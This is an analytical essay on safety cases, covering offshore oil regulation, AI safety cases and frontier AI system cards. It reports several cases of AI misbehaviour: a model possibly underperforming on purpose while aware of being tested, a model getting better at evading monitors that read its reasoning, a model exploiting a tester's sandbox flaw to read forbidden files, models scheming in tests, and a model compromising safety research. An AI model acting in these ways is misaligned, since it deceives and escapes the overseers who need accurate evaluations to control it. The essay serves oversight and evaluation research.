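Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineering professor at MIT, thinks the method itself encouraged the assumption that the Nimrod was safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and discount the rest. An engineer asked to show that a medical pump is safe will collect successful tests. If asked to show that it is dangerous, she might notice that none of those tests checked whether a nurse in a hurry could use it safely.

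*Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, a statement on offshore drilling published by the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. It contrasts this with SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Before then, the navy had lost a submarine every two or three years on average. It has lost no submarine certified under SUBSAFE (the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified). SUBSAFE inspectors ask for records showing that the materials and welds meet the requirements, and they do not accept an argument as a substitute.

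In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review named after Leveson's paper, Wilkinson agreed that confirmation bias is a problem and said the regulator should address it by challenging the author's case. He pointed out that the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on this challenge, while the Nimrod's safety case was a seriously flawed example of the method. He also thought submarines were a poor comparison, because one navy can write detailed rules for its few similar classes of submarine, whereas dozens of companies run oil platforms of very different designs. Wilkinson had helped develop the British regime, so he was defending his own work.

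Leveson had also written that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. But the figures he cited start in the late 1990s, after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether it made platforms safer.

The experiments on accountability partly support Leveson, since people who had already taken a position mostly defended it when they expected an audience. But a railway engineer described a contrary experience in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list. He had set out to show that an emergency door release, which an official inquiry had recommended, made a passenger train safer. As he assembled the safety case, the evidence showed that the device increased the overall risk, and that removing or disabling it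 would be safer. He acknowledged that someone less honest could have left that evidence out.

Another contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* doubted that safety cases worsen confirmation bias, because assessors read much the same documents whether or not anyone calls them a safety case. That is a fair point about assessors, but Leveson's argument is mainly about authors, whose instructions do differ when they are asked for a safety case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without the bias. If so, the practical question is whether someone else will catch what the author missed.

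Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, lists five things that a working safety case regime needs: a system for managing hazards, a duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, the involvement of workers, and a general legal duty on operators to reduce risk. He says that safety cases have worked well only under such a regulator, and that its staff must be paid far more than regulators usually earn if they are to talk to company risk managers as equals. Nobody outside the RAF and its contractors had to accept the Nimrod's safety case, so the accident shows what can happen without independent challenge, but not how often such challenge succeeds.

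### What the evaluations found

The most detailed evidence on regulators' challenges comes from the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The executive enforced the regulations it was evaluating, though it hired university researchers for three of the five studies. By March 1995 its assessors had sent operators 588 formal notes about problems that the operators had to resolve, or might have to resolve, before the assessors could accept a safety case. In a limited sample, around 10% of the notes led to a tangible improvement, such as new equipment or a significant change in management. About 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the other 45% led it to supply more information.

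If that sample was typical, the notes produced about 60 real improvements. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from fire. Such changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. It is hard to say whether 10% is good, because a clarification may be useless paperwork or may make an engineer work out whether a pump will run during a flood. The executive also thought that operators had fixed problems before submitting anything because they expected scrutiny, and its count excludes those fixes.

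The regulator accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after the operators had promised major improvements. A count of refusals also leaves out withdrawn cases. At least one owner withdrew its safety case after the regulator objected, and stopped offering the drilling rig for work in Britain.

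The study's best-known figure is a predicted 70% fall in the risk of death. It comes from 13 installations whose safety cases included estimates of risk before and after planned improvements. In total, deaths were predicted to fall from 4 a year to 1.19. The operators made these estimates themselves, and nobody had yet compared them with actual accidents. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. Across the other ten installations, the predicted risk fell by roughly half. Commercial decisions to reorganise production also contributed, and the executive warned readers not to credit the regulations alone.

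The regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers at 21 companies were broadly positive about them, although many complained about bureaucracy. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were being managed. Their confidence is good news if the platforms became safer, but it could also be the false security Haddon-Cave warned about.

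Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. A 2006 study of similar rules for onshore chemical plants, described by Hopkins, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of major accidents. The researchers hadn't expected to find any, because such accidents are so rare. The campaigning magazine Hazards reported that offshore leaks of oil and gas rose from 61 to 85 in a year, according to official figures released in 2010. The regime didn't prevent that rise, but judging its overall effect would require figures for many more years and some idea of what would have happened without it.

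Twenty years without a disaster is weak evidence that safety cases work. Suppose a country would normally have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average, and that safety cases halve the rate. The chance of having no such disaster in the next 20 years is 61% with safety cases and 37% without them, so that outcome is only about 1.6 times as likely with them. Researchers would learn more from studying more frequent events, such as leaks or failed equipment tests, but those may have different causes from disasters.

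Sujan and colleagues reviewed how six British industries used safety cases: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. They found that these industries had adopted the method because it seemed sensible to write down one's reasons for thinking a system is safe. They found no empirical evidence, apart from anecdotes and case studies, that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Aircraft certification, unlike that of ground systems, does not require a safety case, yet civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate. Railway accidents kept declining after safety cases were introduced, but they had been declining before, and the government was privatising the industry at the same time.

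Sujan and colleagues suggested that hospitals might use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. That would remove one reason to reassure the reader, but also the external pressure that Wilkinson and Hopkins consider essential. Without that pressure, a busy hospital might stop writing safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have spent years developing the method, say in *Safety Cases* that almost nobody has tested whether safety cases work, when they work or why. They point out that a safety case uses money and engineers' time that could have gone into other safety work, so the useful comparison is with what those engineers would have done instead. A company would rarely pay to develop the same system twice under different methods, so Habli and colleagues want researchers to watch engineers at work, identify how a safety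 case is supposed to change their decisions, and look for signs that it does.

Challenges from a strong regulator led to some worthwhile changes offshore and probably deterred some carelessness, but nobody knows whether spending the same money elsewhere would have saved more lives.

### The first safety cases for AI

Two papers brought the method to frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments a company might make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model from causing one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the model. They defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, covered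 a broader range of hazards. Both papers justified the method partly by its use in other industries.

The idea caught on quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them part of its research programme. Researchers there and elsewhere then wrote templates and sketches of safety cases, such as an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and argued that companies should publish reports on how large the risks are.

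Safety researchers at the University of York criticised this work from the standpoint of older industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026). Their main complaint is that AI safety cases begin too late. In a typical sketch of one, a company finishes a model, tests it, fails to find dangerous behaviour and concludes that it can release the model. Aircraft makers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but nobody would accept an engine just because it hadn't failed yet. The makers also rely on years of design decisions.

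The complaint is fair. An AI company that starts its safety case after training can add filters, run more tests or cancel the launch. If it had started earlier, it could also have removed dangerous material from the training data or avoided a design whose reasoning is hard for people to follow. Cancelling is expensive once the company has paid for training, so the safety case's author has more reason to argue that the model is safe.

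Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published template supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with test results alone, without explaining why those results would rule out such attacks. Other researchers have recommended reviewing a company's safety case alongside a "risk case" that argues the opposite. Feakins and colleagues respond that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This shows that the AI researchers misread the history, but not that a written argument for the other side is a bad idea.

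Their deeper argument is that if AI companies should use safety cases because other industries do, then they should also copy the practices that made safety cases useful there. That seems right as far as it goes, but Habli co-wrote both this critique and the paper which found that almost nobody has tested the method. Without that testing, the other industries' record is a weak reason to adopt safety cases for AI, and it can't prove that the traditional approach would serve AI better than the new one.

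### Two worked cases

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative. Their top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and they support it by considering two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding different goals. For each hazard, they call for evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment.

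Their analysis of weapons starts with the cause, which is that a model learns about dangerous topics from its training data. The company can't remove every relevant passage from so much text. It can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but the model will still sometimes comply. Teaching the model to reason about safety rules before answering reduces the risk further. Someone with the authority must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as the tendency to flatter users, which training on human feedback can increase.

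This sketch is better than a bare test score because a reader can see which danger each measure addresses and who accepted the remaining risk. However, it doesn't show how much danger remains after the last step, which the person accepting the risk needs to know. The evidence also comes from existing research on various models, so the sketch shows how a company could organise an argument, but not that any company could complete one.

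On deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that reduced how often models schemed in tests from over 10% of the time to under 1%. The obvious defeater is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests might scheme less in them but just as much elsewhere. This is an undercutting defeater, because the true rate could still be under 1%, but the tests would no longer show it. Engineers in older industries have had little practice with this problem, because products such as infusion pumps don't behave differently when inspected.

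Deciding how much risk to accept is also harder for AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, one could call the expected harm infinite. They suggest the British test of reasonable practicability eases this problem, because a company may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate. But the test compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit. If the harm is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, so the company could never stop. To use the test, it would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on the probability. Hopkins says the British regulator came to rely less on such calculations and more on good industry practice. AI developers have much less established practice to follow, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge.

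### Does the method suit AI?

Safety cases suit AI better than oil platforms in one respect. Wilkinson mainly argued for them because no rulebook could keep up with changing technology, and AI models change far faster than drilling rigs. In a safety case, a company can argue from the features of its own model and explain why an old test no longer works.

The institutions around AI are much weaker. AI companies meet only the first of Hopkins' five conditions reasonably well, since their published frameworks describe how they manage hazards. Neither the American states nor the EU requires a company to have a regulator accept its argument before releasing a model. SB 53 imposes no general duty to reduce risk and gives most employees no part in the analysis. The EU does require companies to reduce systemic risks, but its AI Office has few staff to check that they do.

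A company could still use a safety case to organise its own thinking. Outsiders who read one should remember that much of the method's usefulness offshore probably came from the regulator's questions. If no one can demand answers from the company, a safety case for AI is more like the Nimrod's than an oil platform's.

### Looking for defeaters

Hawkins proposes that authors challenge their own argument while building it. After adding each layer of claims, they ask what could make those claims false or leave them unsupported. They can respond by showing that a challenge is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in a doubtful document, setting conditions on how people use the system, or arranging to monitor it for trouble. They do this before adding the next layer, and they keep a record of the challenges for the independent reviewers who examine the case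 later.

Here is how that might work for the invented model that solved 56 of 100 laboratory problems, against a threshold of 60:

| Claim | Possible defeater | Kind | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ability is below the threshold | The last round of elicitation was still adding points | Undercutting | Continue until the score levels off |
| The model's ability is below the threshold | Another team gets a score of 68 from the same model | Rebutting | Drop the claim and add the safeguards |
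| The problems are a good stand-in for weapon-making | People who do well on them do no better on a long, harmless laboratory project | Undercutting | Find a better test |
| The safeguards stop the model from helping | Testers get past them in an afternoon | Rebutting | Fix the safeguards and test them again |

If the team drew up this table months before the launch, it would have time to act on it.

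An author who challenges her own argument may still choose challenges she can easily answer. In Hawkins' example, the developers consider whether users might modify the pump, say they don't believe it is possible, and cite their own tests as proof that it is tamper-proof. They may be right, but a motivated patient with a screwdriver might find a way. Hawkins also tells authors to concentrate on significant challenges, which keeps the work manageable but lets them decide what counts as significant.

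Hawkins illustrates his process but does not test it. A 1984 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gives it some support. They asked people with strong views on capital punishment to judge studies of whether it deters murder. Telling participants to be fair made little difference, but they became less partisan when the researchers asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. However, it is easier to imagine the opposite result of a study than to think of a hazard that nobody has noticed.

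The evidence for independent challenge is somewhat better, since 10% of regulators' notes led to real improvements offshore. An outsider doesn't share the author's commitment to the launch, although she knows less about the system. The two remedies should work well together, because an outsider who has a record of the author's own challenges can spend her time on those the author missed. Haddon-Cave would also involve the people who operate the system. At an AI company, these include the engineers who run the evaluations and the staff who watch for misuse after release.

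AI companies could test these ideas more cheaply than the oil industry could, because they can give many teams the same system to assess, while an operator can't build the same platform twice. A company could give 20 small teams the same model and test results, with five faults planted in the results. Half of the teams would write an ordinary safety case, and the other half would also have to look for defeaters after each layer of claims. If the second group found four of the faults on average and the first group found two, that would be better evidence for the remedy than any that exists now.

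## How well do model cards and system cards support their claims?

A system card makes much the same claim as a safety case, that a company can release a model at an acceptable level of risk. But the company doesn't have to lay out its argument in a system card. It reports test results and a conclusion, and readers often have to guess how one led to the other.

In the invented example, the model solved 56 of 100 laboratory problems. To justify releasing it without extra safeguards, the author has to infer that its real ability is below 60 and that a model below 60 couldn't help anyone much with a biological weapon. The first inference fails if elicitation was weak.

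It is harder to judge whether 60 is a sensible limit, but knowing how people score on the same problems helps. If trained virologists average 90, a model that scores 56 is probably a poor adviser, but if they average 40, it may already be better than anyone an attacker could hire. When the company chose the limit also matters, because a team that has already seen the score can set the limit above it. Some authors give no limit, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

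### From a score to the model's ability

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the dangerous-capability evaluations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He thought the companies were underestimating their models, and his examples show how much elicitation matters. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why.

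When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had not ruled out that it was.

Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Allowing several attempts can be reasonable, because a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a hacker can try all ten answers to see which one works. Someone making a biological weapon may need weeks in a laboratory to check each answer, so the single-attempt score is more accurate in that case.

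Stein-Perlman called his examples of bad elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show how badly weak elicitation can mislead, but not how often it does.

The format of a test can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could hardly have followed the recommendation, because it published its report first, but readers of the report saw no improvement from o1 to o3 on this test.

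Companies have since become more explicit about elicitation. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it runs capability tests at a model's maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound" on its abilities. That should better show what a determined user could achieve, though better tools might still raise the score. The tests may also be too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

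Evaluation awareness has also made low scores harder to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Some of its biology scores had also fallen slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that the model might be deliberately underperforming. If it was, the lower scores are not evidence that it poses less risk.

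### From ability to danger

OpenAI wrote in its o3 report that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The report gave results from four written tests. o3 came close to the highest score that one of them could usefully measure, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. AI Lab Watch argued that these results seemed to suggest o3 was already dangerous, and that OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. Readers needed to see OpenAI's reason, which may have been a good one, since someone can answer questions about growing a virus without being able to grow one.

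Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were good. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts because they had taken the harder version of the test.

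Comparisons between models can give a false impression of safety. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a weaker model could still be dangerous. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison may help a customer choose between them, but it doesn't show that either is safe enough.

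Vague thresholds cause a similar problem. OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. It did not say how many would be sufficient. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. In an earlier report, it had warned that one biology test had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it omitted that warning and wrote that its models were below the test's threshold.

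### How common are the gaps?

Stein-Perlman is a critic who chose his own examples. Reed and colleagues more systematically compared the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a company should report about its chemical and biological tests. For one test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

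Taken together, the companies did better. Of the 23 items, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one company, so each could improve by copying the others. But none of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. An example question might help an attacker, though the paper suggests removing the most sensitive details. Stating in advance what results would change the conclusion poses little danger to the public.

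Two of the authors graded most of the tests independently, then settled their disagreements with the third author's help and invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM. They deliberately chose detailed reports from three leading companies, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The authors also left out experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task, which may provide better evidence than written questions.

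Staufer and colleagues, who proposed audit cards, looked at who had done the testing and on what terms. They scored 20 reports, giving 0 to 2 points for each kind of information. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for explaining how, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the company had chosen and paid them. Only three reports disclosed anything about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and most of that concerned people hired to provide human comparison scores. None specified when its results would become out of date, such as after a certain amount of further training.

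The sample included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as smaller companies and outside evaluators. It ended in February 2025, before the reports examined by Stein-Perlman and by Reed and colleagues. Mistral and DeepSeek had some of the lowest scores, so the averages understate how much the leading companies disclosed. But the scores of four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that practice varied a good deal within one company.

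*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) graded individual claims on a three-point scale. Of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. This may be because a developer can support a claim about accuracy with a table of scores, but has no obvious equivalent for a claim like "we trained the model to avoid harm".

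These figures are weak evidence about the leading companies' system cards, because the claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can post a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models on their own websites. Mahule doesn't identify the graders in the abstract, and the interval for the overall figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts for the limited number of claims but not for the chance that another grader would have judged them differently.

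### One claim, traced to its evidence

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a shortage of experts is what limits the development of new kinds of weapon, so a model reaches CB-2 if it is capable of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2.

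*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence. Teams used the model to work on a problem involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. These problems were presumably chosen as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders scored the teams' reports, and no report from this or earlier exercises scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cited only superficially relevant papers at times and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. It concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but a poor judge of which ideas were new and which details mattered.

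If the model can't tell a good idea from a bad one, it can't replace an expert who can. This argument is reasonable and more specific than anything Stein-Perlman found in the 2025 reports, but other results from the same exercise are less reassuring. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. At eight hours a day, the model let them do an estimated 15 days' work in two. These are opinions and estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

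A reader still can't tell how close the model came to CB-2. A feasibility score of 3 would be reassuring if expert teams with several weeks and no AI usually scored 8, and worrying if they usually scored 4. The teams also reported significant problems with Anthropic's products and tools that the model may not have caused. Fixing those might raise the scores without any change to the model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a model that crossed it.

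Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic often reasons from one model to the next. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Readers can check whether a model has those weaknesses, and the argument would fail for one that didn't. But small differences add up. Five successive 10% increases in capability amount to a 61% increase, though no single step looks like a reason to change the conclusion.

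The thresholds can change too. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. Readers have to compare the old and new wording to tell whether the thresholds became easier to satisfy.

Anthropic's conclusion about AI research is harder to accept than the one about weapons. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, and Mowshowitz objected. As with the score of 56, the best estimate is just below the threshold and the uncertainty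 extends well above it.

### Recent cards compared

OpenAI has answered one of the 2025 criticisms, that readers couldn't tell which tests had influenced the decision. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests for the "High" biology threshold, tests for the more serious "Critical" threshold, and tests included only for information.

OpenAI has also published a written description of its Critical threshold for hacking. A model can meet it by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. Readers can argue about how many systems count as "many", but they know what OpenAI was looking for.

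*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) is the best comparison for some of the other companies. Samadi, working alone, examined eight system cards and similar documents published by June 2026, and assessed whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from the tests to the decision to release, not whether the tests were good. The table draws on this study for Google and Meta.

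| Company and model | Main conclusion | What helps a reader check it | What is still hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Scores, graders' estimates and a description of the model's weaknesses | What score would have crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical for hacking, High for biology and for AI self-improvement | Separate sections for the tests behind each rating | Whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests |
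| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels | A separate report that defines the levels | What the conclusion means, for someone who reads only the short model card |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Probably high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, acceptable after them | Separate accounts of the risk with and without safeguards | Whether the safeguards would stop a determined user |
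| xAI, its 2025 models | The models refuse almost all harmful requests, and filters block misuse related to weapons | Refusal rates, with and without attempts to trick the model | What the filters are and how well they work |

The last three rows may not reflect current practice. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 cards, lists newer ones for xAI's Grok 4.6 (August 2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026).

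Meta's distinction between a model's risk before and after safeguards reflects a wider change. In early 2025 the leading companies mostly argued that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Within months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their best models might help someone make a biological weapon, and they began to rely on safeguards instead. Many of the 2025 criticisms were about evidence that models lacked an ability. Such evidence matters less when a company admits that its model may have the ability. Readers now need to know how long a skilled attacker takes to get past the filters and whether the company always leaves them on.

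Some of the newer tests are too small to support much of a conclusion. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model got 14 of 21 right on a right-or-wrong test, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 45% to 83%. OpenAI reasonably calls the test exploratory. Using unpublished results does keep the answers out of the model's training data.

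### The case for system cards

Companies publish results in system cards that they would leave out of an advertisement. OpenAI disclosed that, in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also disclosed that both new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, a problem it tried to reduce before release. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and reported that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that, in its tests of AI agents, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company had evaluated.

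Companies also sometimes give their own models unfavourable ratings. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High level for AI self-improvement. Such admissions make the favourable ratings more believable, but a company loses less by making them than it once might have, because it can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it strengthens the safeguards. They would be better evidence of candour if a rating had led a company to cancel a launch.

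A company can also publish an awkward result and then explain it away. A version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and measured influence over simulated people. The first reason is sound, since a high score on an easy test proves little, while a low score would have been real evidence of safety. But the second reason should apply to any score, because if simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, a low score would have been inconclusive too.

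Outside testers now disclose some of the context that Staufer and colleagues found missing. METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of access for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. It also had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. This disclosure lets readers take Anthropic's role into account, though they might prefer a text that Anthropic couldn't edit.

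In one recent case, OpenAI changed a model before release because of outside testing. It gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days later. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened the backup to those filters. OpenAI released the model on November 17, four days after SecureBio's final report, which would have left little time to fix any serious problem found at the end.

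A system card that discloses unfavourable results gives critics evidence they might otherwise lack. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. It also notes that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic had included that result, but the researchers thought it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found similar regressions in an OpenAI card, and thought Anthropic gave more information than its competitors about how its models compared with others.

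Companies also correct their cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic listed several changes, including corrections to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI (2026) kept a similar log for GPT-6 Astra and added results from updated versions of its alignment tests. These logs let readers see what has changed since launch.

### Does length help?

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 has 124 pages, and its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 210. The later card spends 16 pages on chemical and biological tests and about 40 on abilities such as coding, mathematics and office work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also spends 16 pages on biology tests.

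The extra pages can be useful. A ten-page card would probably have no room for a minor sandbox escape, or for enough detail to let Simula find regressions that the summary understated. But irrelevant information can make a conscientious reader underrate an important fact, and some pages seem to be there to protect the developer. Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, skipped parts of OpenAI's that he thought "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but contained no surprises. Samadi argues that length can itself make a card harder to understand, and that cards should be judged by whether a reader can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

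An AI model can now search a 200-page card in seconds, which makes facts easier to find, but it can't find reasons the company left out. AI Lab Watch asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thought this should be easy. For the invented model, the explanation would take three sentences: "The model scored 56, and trained virologists average 70. We would have added safeguards at 60, because people who score that high can usually complete a similar but harmless laboratory project. The score was still rising when we stopped, so another week of testing could change our conclusion."

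## What does outside review do to a company's risk report?

A reviewer with private access can ask a company to fill gaps in a system card that other readers can only complain about. METR, the non-profit evaluator, has done this with three of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. Each time, it published its objections and reported how many it had dropped after Anthropic revised the text, so outsiders can see much of what the review changed.

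### A question about training

METR's first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. They concluded that the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Their main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

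Anthropic sent METR a draft ten weeks before publication. METR received the unredacted text, a review by Anthropic's own Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR also asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR would otherwise have had to assume, such as that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

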